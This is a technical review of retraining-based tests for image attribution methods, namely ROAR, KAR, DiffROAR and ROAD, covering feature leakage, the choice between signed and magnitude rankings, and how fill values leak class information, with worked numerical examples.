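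| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 72.58 ± 0.69 | 74.05 ± 0.72 | −1.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad | 83.45 ± 0.59 | 84.16 ± 0.72 | −0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 83.86 ± 1.10 | 79.54 ± 1.58 | 4.32 |
| STL10 | Random | 60.19 ± 0.83 | 60.19 ± 0.83 | 0 |
| STL10 | Input gradient | 60.42 ± 0.63 | 62.16 ± 0.93 | −1.74 |
| STL10 | SmoothGrad | 62.71 ± 0.26 | 65.85 ± 0.25 | −3.14 |
| STL10 | Integrated Gradients | 71.99 ± 0.21 | 60.66 ± 0.24 | 11.33 |

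On every data set, Integrated Gradients ranks first by average under KAR, followed by SmoothGrad and then the input gradient, whereas the order under ROAR is different for each data set. Cai and colleagues write that Integrated Gradients consistently outperforms the other explainers under lowest-first removal. That holds on STL10, where it leads by 9 points, and on MNIST, where its lead of 1.65 points is about ten times the larger standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, its lead over SmoothGrad is 0.41 points, smaller than the standard deviation of either, so the two are tied. On STL10, the input gradient is indistinguishable from random pixels.

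They also write that KAR discriminates well. If a gap counts as clear when it is larger than both standard deviations, KAR and ROAR each separate eight of the nine pairs of explainers. So KAR does discriminate well, but no better than ROAR. Its advantage is the stable order of the explainers. Even that is hard to interpret, because each data set had its own network architecture and an explainer might really work better on one architecture than on another.

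### DiffROAR

Either end of a ranking can look good for reasons unconnected with the explainer, so it makes sense to compare the two ends directly. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli do this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a score called DiffROAR. They first define the predictive power of a way of selecting pixels as the best accuracy that a given architecture can reach on images reduced to those pixels. Retraining gives an estimate of it. For an explainer g and a share k of the pixels,

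DiffROAR(g, k) = PredPower(top k kept) − PredPower(bottom k kept).

In the notation used for KAR and ROAR, this is K(g, 1 − k) − A(g, 1 − k), with both accuracies measured at the removal fraction t = 1 − k. A positive value means the high-ranked pixels are more useful for the task than the low-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average, and every ranking scores zero at k = 100% because both sets of images are then complete.

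Subtracting one score from the other cancels any effect that makes both ends of a ranking equally informative. Hooker and colleagues' edge filter beat random pixels under KAR, but its difference score at k = 10% is within half a point of zero on all three data sets. Their three basic explainers score between 0.5 and 2.8 points. SmoothGrad-Squared with the input gradient scores 52 points on ImageNet, nearly all of it from ROAR.

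A DiffROAR score depends on whether k is the share of pixels kept or the share removed, so it is important to check which is meant. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses DiffROAR but describes it as the difference in predictive power with the top k and the bottom k of the pixels removed. Taken literally, that is a different quantity. For SmoothGrad-Squared with the input gradient on ImageNet, the difference between keeping the top 10% and keeping the bottom 10% is 63.25 − 11.09 = 52.16. Removing the bottom 10% gives 73.96% and removing the top 10% gives 69.35%, a difference of 4.61 whose sign depends on the order of subtraction.

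The last column of the table from Cai and colleagues is this difference at k = 10%, except that they rank by signed score while the original DiffROAR ranks by gradient magnitude. On CIFAR-10 and STL10, Integrated Gradients comes first, as it does under KAR. On MNIST it falls from first under KAR to last, with 2.0 points against 8.0 for SmoothGrad and 5.5 for the input gradient, and these gaps are far too large to be noise.

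A difference can mislead, as it does on MNIST. The top tenth of the pixels by Integrated Gradients gave 98.99%, against 99.04% for the whole image, so the first term could hardly be higher. Integrated Gradients still comes last because its bottom tenth also gave 97.02%. This is likely with digits because Cai and colleagues use the baseline of Integrated Gradients as the fill value. If that baseline is black, Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero to every black pixel, and both ends of its ranking are mostly ink. An input gradient can give a high score to a black pixel, and keeping a black pixel in an image filled with black adds nothing. Integrated Gradients therefore keeps more of the digit in either order, which helps it under KAR, hurts it under ROAR, and largely cancels in the difference.

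Cai and colleagues suggest a more modest way to combine the tests, using only the sign of the difference between KAR and ROAR accuracy. For an effective explainer, KAR accuracy should be higher, because features with positive scores should support the decision more directly than features with negative scores. If it isn't, the explainer may be assigning the wrong signs. Integrated Gradients passes on all three data sets. The input gradient fails on CIFAR-10 and STL10, and SmoothGrad fails clearly on STL10. Cai and colleagues also propose a combined score, the area between two accuracy curves, which they compute by fine-tuning the explained model instead of retraining. A rank correlation between the explainer orders from KAR and ROAR measures how well the tests agree, but it does not score individual explainers.

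### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built DiffROAR to test the assumption that input coordinates with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than those with smaller ones. They applied it to plain input gradients, ranked by magnitude, with k running from 5% to 100% and five runs for each setting. Some of the explained networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training on images altered to cause errors.

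The results for ordinary networks depended on the data and the architecture. For simple fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive at every k below 100% on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, but about as low as a random ranking's on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes, DiffROAR was negative when k was below about 40%, meaning that classifiers trained on the pixels with the smallest gradients did better than those trained on the pixels with the largest.

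For adversarially trained networks, DiffROAR was positive on all four data sets and increased with the size of the perturbations used in training. On SVHN at k = 10%, these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than ordinarily trained ones. At k = 5%, one of them had a top-k accuracy about 40 points above its bottom-k accuracy. Three other architectures, DenseNet-121, Inception-V3 and VGG-11, scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points at k = 20% after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. Changing the learning rate, momentum or weight decay used in retraining did not change the pattern on CIFAR-10.

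Earlier work had found a similar pattern using the two removal orders separately. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) scored the gradient and Gradient times Input by ROAR and KAR, and the scores generally rose with the strength of the attack used in training. The exception was the plain gradient under KAR for networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length.

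DiffROAR may be negative because the gradients misrepresent what the network uses, or because the retrained networks learned to use something else. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* calls the assumption that retrained networks learn the same features as the original the major limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR. The paper cites evidence that separate runs of one architecture learn similar features, but that evidence comes from unaltered data. To distinguish between the two causes, the researchers needed images for which they knew what the network was using.

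### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same pattern in every image, a square with its diagonals, so it carries no information about the class. The order of the blocks is random.

Networks trained on BlockMNIST reach 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the null block leaves their predictions unchanged on almost every image, so in practice they use only the digit. A correct attribution would therefore mark only the digit. Input gradients marked both blocks in the ordinary networks (a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network), but only the digit in adversarially trained networks. The results were the same for the digits 2 and 4, for 3 and 7, and for all ten digits as separate classes.

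The BlockMNIST experiment involves no retraining, which makes it valuable evidence about DiffROAR. Input gradients of ordinary networks fail on BlockMNIST for reasons unrelated to fill values or residual information. The gradients themselves are poor attributions, so a low DiffROAR score for them on photographs may well be correct.

The researchers attribute the fault to what they call feature leakage: the gradients for one image also mark places where the useful features appear in other images. To check this, they made BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. When ordinary networks were trained on it, their gradients marked the digit but not the null block. Those networks had learned to detect digits only at the top, and their accuracy fell to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom.

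The gradient in the null block is correct as a derivative. It measures how the score would change if something like a digit stroke appeared there, and the score would change in a network that has learned to find digits in either place. But this is not evidence that the lines in the null block mattered to the prediction.

A smaller example shows the same effect and is simple enough for a proof. Each input has ten numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1. One of the first five numbers, chosen at random for each input, equals y, and the other nine are 0. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli prove a more general version, with blocks of numbers and a little noise, for a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. They show that one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient of exactly the same size on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the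 second half. This gradient separates the blocks where the signal can occur from those where it never does, but it doesn't show which block holds the signal in a given input. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on the ten-number data, but adversarially trained ones singled out the number equal to y.

If ties are broken at random, the top-ranked number under this leaking gradient is the right one a fifth of the time. At k = 10%, only that number is kept, and a new model has to guess whenever it is the wrong one, so accuracy is 60%. Keeping only the bottom-ranked number, which is always useless, gives 50%. DiffROAR is therefore 10 points, where a perfect explainer would get 50. At k = 50%, all five candidates are kept, and the leaking gradient gets the same 50 points as a perfect explainer, so leakage can go completely undetected at large k. Leakage also never makes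 the score negative in this example, which suggests that the negative values for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 have some further cause.

### Integrated Gradients as a yardstick

On theoretical grounds, Cai and colleagues expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it has an explicit baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat the input gradient because it averages out noise. KAR produced this order and ROAR didn't, which they count in KAR's favour.

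The theory doesn't predict that order. Sarpong and Commey note that a statement such as "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a particular data set or architecture. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so it implies nothing about how well a new network will classify images from the top-scoring tenth of the pixels.

Cai and colleagues give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, which satisfies completeness because f is 0 at both points. But changing either feature alone would change the output, and a ranking by these scores would put both below any feature with even a tiny positive score.

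The BlockMNIST results support the same conclusion. In ordinary networks, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and a method that slides a blank patch over the image all marked the null block. In the ten-number example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would avoid the leak, because it multiplies by the input and the wrong candidates are all 0. The multiplication doesn't help on BlockMNIST, because the null block contains bright lines. Completeness doesn't prevent the leak either, because positive and negative scores within the null block can cancel.

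The argument is also circular. In a fine-tuned version of the keep test on Swin-T, a transformer, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random. Cai and colleagues treat this as a failure of Integrated Gradients and look for causes in its integration path. They may be right, since the heatmaps show high scores in uninformative regions. But if agreement with the theory is evidence for the test, disagreement should be evidence against it. Someone who trusts Integrated Gradients enough to calibrate KAR with it has little reason to then evaluate Integrated Gradients with KAR.

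Data with a known correct ranking would remove the circularity, because a tester could check whether that ranking does better on KAR than a leaking one. Cai and colleagues ran KAR only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, where nobody knows the correct ranking.

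## Ranking by signed score or by magnitude

A tester can sort signed attributions by value, from the most positive to the most negative, or by magnitude, ignoring the sign. Suppose five pixels score +5, +1, 0, −1 and −4, and the tester hides the top two. Sorting by value hides +5 and +1, while sorting by magnitude hides +5 and −4. The choice makes no difference for SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad or Grad-CAM, whose scores are never negative.

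The choice matters most when the removal fraction t is high. At t = 0.9, highest-first removal by signed score leaves only the tenth of pixels with the lowest scores. If at least a tenth of the pixels have negative scores, all the remaining pixels are negative, and they include the most negative in the image. In the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues, accuracy with Integrated Gradients was higher than with random removal by 0.5 points at t = 0.1, 2.9 points at t = 0.5 and 4.7 points at t = 0.9. Cai and colleagues argue that the negative pixels cause this, and call it the sign issue.

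### Evidence for a rival class

A feature often gets a negative score because it is stronger evidence for another class that shares it. Cai and colleagues call a set of features S₂ secondary evidence for class y if S₂ carries some information about y, but less than another set S₁ does and less than S₂ carries about a rival class y*. Their first theorem is that highest-first removal increases the mutual information between S₂ and y.

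For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs, 100 from each of ten classes of animal. Curved horns appear in all 100 impala photographs, in 50 of the gazelle photographs and nowhere else. The explained model treats horns as evidence for "impala". ROAR therefore hides the horns in impala photographs, where they get high scores, but leaves them in gazelle photographs, where they get negative scores. Afterwards, every photograph that still has horns shows a gazelle.

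| Horns hidden in | Photographs with horns | Gazelles among them | Photographs without horns | Gazelles among them | Information about "gazelle or not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No photographs | 150 | 50 | 850 | 50 | 0.06 bits |
| Half of the impala photographs | 100 | 50 | 900 | 50 | 0.09 bits |
| All impala photographs | 50 | 50 | 950 | 50 | 0.19 bits |

Before anyone looks at a photograph, the uncertainty about whether it shows a gazelle is 0.469 bits. In the original data, 0.918 bits remain if the photograph has horns and 0.323 if it does not, for a weighted average of 0.412. The horns therefore provide 0.057 bits of information. After ROAR hides the horns in every impala photograph, no uncertainty remains for photographs with visible horns, and 0.297 bits remain for the other 950. The average falls to 0.283 bits, so the horns now provide 0.186 bits.

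Cai and colleagues show the same effect in handwritten digits. In one image of a 7, the pixels with negative scores form a 1, and in one image of a 9 they form a 4. A retrained network can learn to classify a shape like a 1 as a 7 if ROAR has removed the corresponding strokes from the real 1s.

The extra information comes from the explained model, whose predictions determine where the horns are hidden. It does not make the altered photographs as a whole more informative than the originals, because attributions for the predicted class add no information about the true label. The theorem therefore shows how a single feature can become more useful, but does not prove that ROAR leaves more information than random removal.

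### When the theorem holds

The proof assumes that only two classes share the feature and that removal eliminates it completely from the other class but leaves it intact in class y. For features shared by more than two classes, Cai and colleagues split the classes into two groups by the sign of the feature's attribution and apply the same argument to the group with negative scores.

Even partial removal can increase the information, because the information depends on how often the feature appears in class y compared with all the other images. Horns appear in 50% of the gazelle photographs and 11% of the others. Hiding any of the impalas' horns widens this difference and so increases the information, as the middle row of the table shows. If ROAR also hides some of the gazelles' horns, the information increases less and may fall.

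The published proof also uses a first-order approximation, which is accurate only when removal affects a small share of the images. In the horn example, it gives an increase of 0.146 bits, compared with the true 0.129. With fewer classes, the error can be much larger. Suppose there are three classes of 100 photographs each, and horns appear in all the impala photographs, 10 of the gazelle photographs and none of the zebra photographs. This example meets the theorem's stated conditions, and the approximation predicts an increase of 0.19 bits, but the information actually falls from 0.13 to 0.05 bits. It falls because the absence of horns was useful evidence for "gazelle" before removal, since it ruled out impalas, and ROAR destroys that evidence.

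The theorem is therefore false in general, but it holds exactly whenever the feature is at least as common in class y as in the other images taken together. With 1,000 classes and a feature that only two of them share, this condition is nearly always met. It is less likely to be met for a feature like fur, which many classes share.

The same leak can affect KAR. When a tester keeps the features with the highest signed scores, the horns stay in the impala photographs and disappear from the gazelle ones. In the example with ten classes, the information that horns carry about whether a photograph shows an impala increases from 0.33 to 0.47 bits, enough to identify every impala. This raises the retrained accuracy, which improves the explainer's score under KAR. Cai and colleagues recommend KAR partly because it avoids the distortion in ROAR, but KAR may raise the scores of signed explainers where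 ROAR lowers them.

### How softmax can reverse the sign

Cai and colleagues' second theorem shows that a negative score on the gazelle itself can be correct, even though it looks like an explainer error. A feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower the class's probability after the softmax, because that probability also depends on the other classes' scores.

Suppose adding a feature raises the raw gazelle score by 1 and the raw impala score by 2, and does not change the zebra score.

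| Class | Raw score without the feature | Raw score with it | Probability without it | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | 3 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Impala | 1 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Zebra | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The model predicts "gazelle" with or without the feature. An attribution for the raw gazelle score gives the feature +1, while an attribution for the gazelle probability gives it −0.12. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The feature multiplies the gazelle term by e¹ = 2.72 but the sum of the impala and zebra terms by 5.67, so the gazelle's share falls.

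Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Let ξₖ be the amount that the feature adds to the raw score of class k. The feature is a weak positive contributor to class y if

1 < exp(ξ_y) < Σ wₖ exp(ξₖ), summed over the classes other than y.

The weight wₖ is the probability of class k given that the class is not y, calculated with the feature absent. Here the condition is 1 < 2.72 < 5.67. The proof uses no approximation, but it assumes that a feature can be removed perfectly, which real fill values do not achieve.

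This theorem cannot explain Hooker and colleagues' results, because their attributions explain the raw score, whereas the formulas in Cai and colleagues' paper use the probability. Switching to the raw score prevents this reversal but does not remove all negative attributions, since a feature can lower the raw score too. The sign of a raw-score attribution is not always more meaningful, either. If a feature adds 1 to the raw score of every class, its attribution is positive for every class, but the probabilities don't change.

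### Magnitude-ranked ROAR

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose |ROAR|, which ranks features by the absolute value of their attributions and hides the largest first. In the horn example, the horns have large scores in both gazelle and impala photographs, positive in one class and negative in the other. If those scores are large enough, |ROAR| hides the horns in both classes, so they no longer distinguish the two.

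Because |ROAR| ignores sign, an explainer that reversed the sign of every attribution would get exactly the same result. The test therefore does not measure whether the explainer distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Cai and colleagues also note that |ROAR| is still sensitive to redundant features, which can be informative but have scores near zero.

With colour images, the tester also has to decide whether to take absolute values before or after adding up a pixel's channel scores. If the three channels score +2, −2 and 0, adding them first gives zero and ranks the pixel last, while adding their absolute values gives 4. Both procedures rank by magnitude, but they can hide different pixels.

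Cai and colleagues report that ranking by magnitude with Integrated Gradients left accuracy 6 points lower than random removal did at t = 0.9. This gap matches their ImageNet result from fine-tuning the last layer. Their tables give no accuracies for |ROAR| with full retraining, an experiment Hooker and colleagues had already run in 2019 under a different name.

### How much the sign explains

Squaring attributions gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, so Hooker and colleagues' test of squared basic explainers was |ROAR| with full retraining. The squared explainers did slightly better than random removal. The largest reported gain was for Guided Backprop, where accuracy at t = 0.9 fell by 8.43 points, with a margin of 0.97. They concluded that the magnitude of these scores may indicate a feature's importance much better than their sign.

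The result supports Cai and colleagues' explanation of why the basic explainers did worse than random removal, since changing only the treatment of signs made them do better than it. But the squared versions still did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues do not name the data set for the 8.43-point gain. If it was ImageNet, squaring lowered the accuracy for Guided Backprop from 70.38% to about 62%, compared with 63.53% for random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared lowered it to 15.53%. The sign would then account for about 8 of the 55 points between Guided Backprop and its SmoothGrad-Squared version.

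Cai and colleagues treat the results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad as equivalent to |ROAR|. This is correct for the heatmaps these methods produce, but the results don't show how the underlying explainers would perform if ranked by magnitude. Suppose one pixel has gradients of +5 and −5 in two noisy copies of an image, and another has +1 in both. SmoothGrad gives them averages of 0 and 1, and taking absolute values does not change that order. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 25 and 1, which reverses the order, because squaring before averaging preserves strong responses that would otherwise cancel. Such reversals may be common, since the noisy gradients average to nearly zero for many images. Hooker and colleagues also observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seem to remove whole objects, and the smooth shape of the hidden region may itself lower accuracy.

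Ranking by magnitude can still give poor results. The negative DiffROAR scores for ordinary ResNets in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* came from rankings by gradient magnitude, so ranking by signed score cannot explain them. Using gradients of the training loss instead of the class score gave similar results. A gradient's magnitude, like its sign, can be a poor attribution, for instance because of feature leakage. In Cai and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the magnitude test, none of the three explainers beat random removal on CIFAR-10.

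### Matching the ranking to the measurement

Cai and colleagues link their first theorem to an earlier remark about information swapping in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020). That paper introduced TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature joins the others, over every order in which the features could join.

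Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out of their tests because a retrained model can "swap dependence among correlated input features". For example, if a tester hides one blood pressure reading, the retrained model may rely on another. This redundancy problem can arise even if every attribution is positive. Cai and colleagues' theorem describes a different process, in which hiding a feature in one class makes it more informative about another class.

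The tests that Lundberg and colleagues used instead show when a signed ranking makes sense. Their preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), defines six measures, none of which involves retraining:

| Features ranked first | What the tester measures | Good result when removing them | Good result when keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | Model output | Output falls | Output stays high |
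| Most negative | Model output | Output rises | Output stays low |
| Largest absolute value | Accuracy | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |

The preprint applies each measure with three ways of hiding features: replacing them with their mean, sampling values from other examples, and estimating them from the remaining features. The published paper keeps the first two and compares ten explanation methods on three medical data sets, using 15 metrics, including running time.

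The signed measures track the output because a positive attribution is meant to identify a feature that raises the output. ROAR measures accuracy, and a feature that lowers a patient's predicted risk can be as important for an accurate prediction as one that raises it. By this reasoning, ROAR should rank features by magnitude.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, tested this on regression, which has no rival classes. Their models predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 columns and the invariant mass of electron pairs at CERN from 16. They scored the features with Integrated Gradients and with Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling, and ranked them by signed score and by absolute value. They then replaced the top-ranked features with the mean, or with the most common value for discrete features, retrained the model five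 times at each removal fraction, and measured its error on held-out data.

Hama and colleagues expected the absolute ranking to win clearly, because the error depends on the size of a feature's effect and not its direction, but the signed ranking did nearly as well. However, the error rose almost linearly as they removed features, so removing the features ranked most important raised it about as much as removing the rest. They suggest that the explainers may have failed to find the important features, or that the features may be able to replace one another. The collision data is highly redundant in this way, since 8 of its 16 features are calculated from the other 8. Because the order of removal made so little difference, the experiment can't show much about whether the sign matters.

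## Choosing what replaces the removed features

Hooker and colleagues filled the hidden pixels with the mean colour because it carries no information about the class. But a network can easily detect a patch of uniform colour, and the patch's position may depend on the class. Suppose one class of pictures has an object on the left and the other has the same object on the right. A good explainer ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR paints over the object in grey. The retrained network can still reach 100% accuracy by detecting which side the grey patch is on, so the explainer gets the worst possible score even though it ranked the right pixels highest.

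The example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which calls the effect "class information leakage". The information leaks through the mask, the map of which pixels the tester has hidden. The mask encodes the old network's prediction in a form that the new network can easily learn, even though it adds no information about the class that the whole image lacked.

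### Separating the mask from the pixels

Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after filling. The image and the mask together carry a certain amount of information about the class, and that total is the same whether one starts with the image or with the mask:

I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M).

Moving one term to the other side gives the decomposition that Rong and colleagues use:

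I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the residual information, which limits the accuracy of any retrained model. For two equally frequent classes, Rong and colleagues give limits in both directions. With 0.28 bits of residual information, for example, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 64% and 80%. The three terms on the right are:

- Feature information, I(C; x′ | M), is what the filled image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. Rong and colleagues argue that an evaluation should measure only this term.
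- Mask information, I(C; M), is what the mask reveals about the class without any pixel values.
- The mitigator, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the filled image. It cancels mask information that a network cannot recover from the image.

With a fill value that never occurs naturally, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the filled image, so knowing the mask adds nothing and the mitigator is zero. In the left-or-right example, the feature information is 0 bits, the mask information is 1 bit and the mitigator is 0, so the residual information is 1 bit and the network is always right. If the tester instead filled the gap with seamless background, nobody could locate the gap, so knowing the mask would add 1 bit to the information in the image. The mitigator would be 1 bit, and the residual information would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

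Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks leak by training a ResNet-18 on only the black-and-white masks for CIFAR-10 images. They tested eight explainers: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, the network classified almost 80% of the test images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

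By Fano's inequality, 80% accuracy on ten equally frequent classes requires at least 1.97 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class. That leaves at most about 1.4 bits for the feature information, regardless of how much information the remaining pixels contain on their own.

To check the mitigator, a small network with three convolutional layers was trained to label each pixel as original or filled. Its error rate was almost zero when the fill value was the mean colour. The mask is therefore both informative and easy to recover, and the mitigator must be close to zero.

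### The effect on each removal order

Leakage raises retrained accuracy whether the tester hides the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features, so it makes an explainer look worse under ROAR and better under KAR. An explainer can get a perfect KAR score without identifying any important pixels if it hides pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other.

The random control doesn't cancel this effect, because a random mask contains no information about the class. Leakage therefore puts an explainer at a disadvantage to the control under ROAR. This fits the results of Hooker and colleagues, whose three basic explainers did worse than random pixels under ROAR at t = 0.9 and better under KAR. The sign issue would produce the same pattern, and ranking by magnitude doesn't separate the two explanations, since it changes both the mask's shape and the treatment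 of negative scores. Leakage can't explain all the results, because on ImageNet SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did very well under ROAR and mostly badly under KAR, the reverse of what leakage would produce.

### Filling a gap from its neighbours

If the mask contains class information, the tester can try to keep it out of the filled image. The filled image and the mask can't be fully independent when both depend on the class, so Rong and colleagues settle for a weaker condition they call minimally revealing imputation (imputation means filling in missing values). Within each class, the filled image and the mask should be independent, and overall they should share as little information as possible. The mitigator then roughly cancels the mask information, leaving only the feature information.

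Their practical version is Noisy Linear Imputation. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, with a correlation on CIFAR-10 of 0.89 for pixels that share a side and 0.82 for diagonal neighbours. Each hidden pixel therefore gets a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

x(i, j) = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

A direct neighbour counts twice as much as a diagonal one because it is one step away on the pixel grid instead of two. The four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to 1.

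Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and one pixel is missing. The tester fills it with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and the diagonal neighbours are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, each group adds up to 2.4, so the average is 2.4/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.6. The tester then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the final value is between 0.5 and 0.7 about two thirds of the time. Without the noise, a network could learn to detect the filled-in pixels because they would exactly equal the weighted average of their neighbours.

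When two missing pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation. Suppose pixels a and b share a side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.5 to a and 0.4 to b. Then a = 0.5 + b/6 and b = 0.4 + a/6, which gives a value of about 0.58 for a and 0.50 for b. An image with thousands of missing pixels gives thousands of such equations, but each contains at most nine unknowns, so a computer can solve them quickly.

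The detector network made far more errors on these images than on images with a constant fill. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates the missing pixels and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Its fills looked the most natural and were the hardest to detect. But it added new markings to a dog, produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing, and needed its own training and tuning. They therefore recommend the linear method.

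The table gives retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients.

| Fill | ROAR, t = 0.5 | ROAR, t = 0.9 | KAR, t = 0.5 | KAR, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 74.95 | 65.18 | 81.34 | 76.86 |
| Noisy Linear Imputation | 67.52 | 60.37 | 81.31 | 72.83 |
| GAN | 70.72 | 59.37 | 78.24 | 68.69 |

Replacing the mean colour with Noisy Linear Imputation lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points under ROAR, and by 4 points under KAR at t = 0.9. Both drops are consistent with less leakage, though some of the loss may come from the added noise and false detail, which make images harder to learn from.

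A more ambitious fill would draw the missing values at random from their distribution given the visible ones. *Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that this prevents leakage, because the filled inputs follow the same distribution as real inputs and a network cannot tell them apart. The derivation treats the set of kept features as fixed, but an explainer picks a different set for each image. A perfect fill can also put back what the tester removed. In the left-or-right example, an empty right side implies the object is on the left, so the fill would draw a new object there and accuracy would return to 100%.

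### Whether the two orders agree

Rong and colleagues noticed that ROAR and KAR often rank attribution methods in contradictory orders, and suspected that leakage was the cause. When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, SmoothGrad ranked last among the four versions of Integrated Gradients under ROAR but first under KAR. With Noisy Linear Imputation, SmoothGrad ranked first in both tests, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

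To measure agreement, they ranked all eight explainers at each removal fraction and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. They later repeated the experiment on Food-101 with a ResNet-50.

| Rankings compared | Data set | Mean colour | Noisy Linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first, both retrained | CIFAR-10 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
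| | Food-101 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, neither retrained | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| | Food-101 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Retrained and not retrained, highest-first | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Food-101 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Retrained and not retrained, lowest-first | CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Food-101 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10 with retraining, replacing the mean colour with Noisy Linear Imputation raises the correlation between the ROAR and KAR rankings from −0.01 to 0.61. Most of this comes from a change in the ROAR ranking. The correlation is 0.48 when only ROAR uses the new fill and 0.16 when only KAR does. The KAR rankings under the two fills correlate at 0.87, compared with 0.68 for ROAR, so KAR has the advantage of depending less on the fill.

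The GAN results don't fit the leakage explanation very well. If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement, the fill that hides the mask best should produce the most agreement, but on CIFAR-10 the GAN gives only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. This may be because the GAN adds false detail to the images.

The Food-101 results are a bigger problem, because without retraining, Noisy Linear Imputation lowered the agreement between the highest-first and lowest-first orders from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the accuracy curves are so close together that small differences can change the ranking of explainers. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since one explainer may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding important ones. That seems right, but it also weakens the case for using agreement to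 measure a test's quality, as does the fact that two tests can agree because they share a bias.

### ROAD

The rankings in the lower half of the table are more consistent. With Noisy Linear Imputation, explainers ranked nearly the same with and without retraining, on both data sets and in both removal orders. Rong and colleagues concluded that the tester can skip retraining and run the filled test images through the model being explained. They call this test ROAD (Remove and Debias).

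On one graphics card, evaluating Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR, 4,686 seconds with retraining and Noisy Linear Imputation, and 33.3 seconds with ROAD. ROAD took less than 1% as long as either of the other two.

ROAD tests the explained model without retraining it, on filled images that still differ from the training data. With half of the pixels hidden highest-first by SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, the explained model classified 45.63% of the images correctly and a retrained one 67.52%. This gap of 22 points is much smaller than the 60 points with the mean colour (14.67% against 74.95%), but it grows to 36 points at t = 0.9. Hiding the lowest-ranked half instead almost closes the gap (80.97% against 81.31%). The evidence for skipping retraining is therefore that the explainers keep the same order without it, and a ROAD accuracy by itself doesn't measure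 how much information remains.

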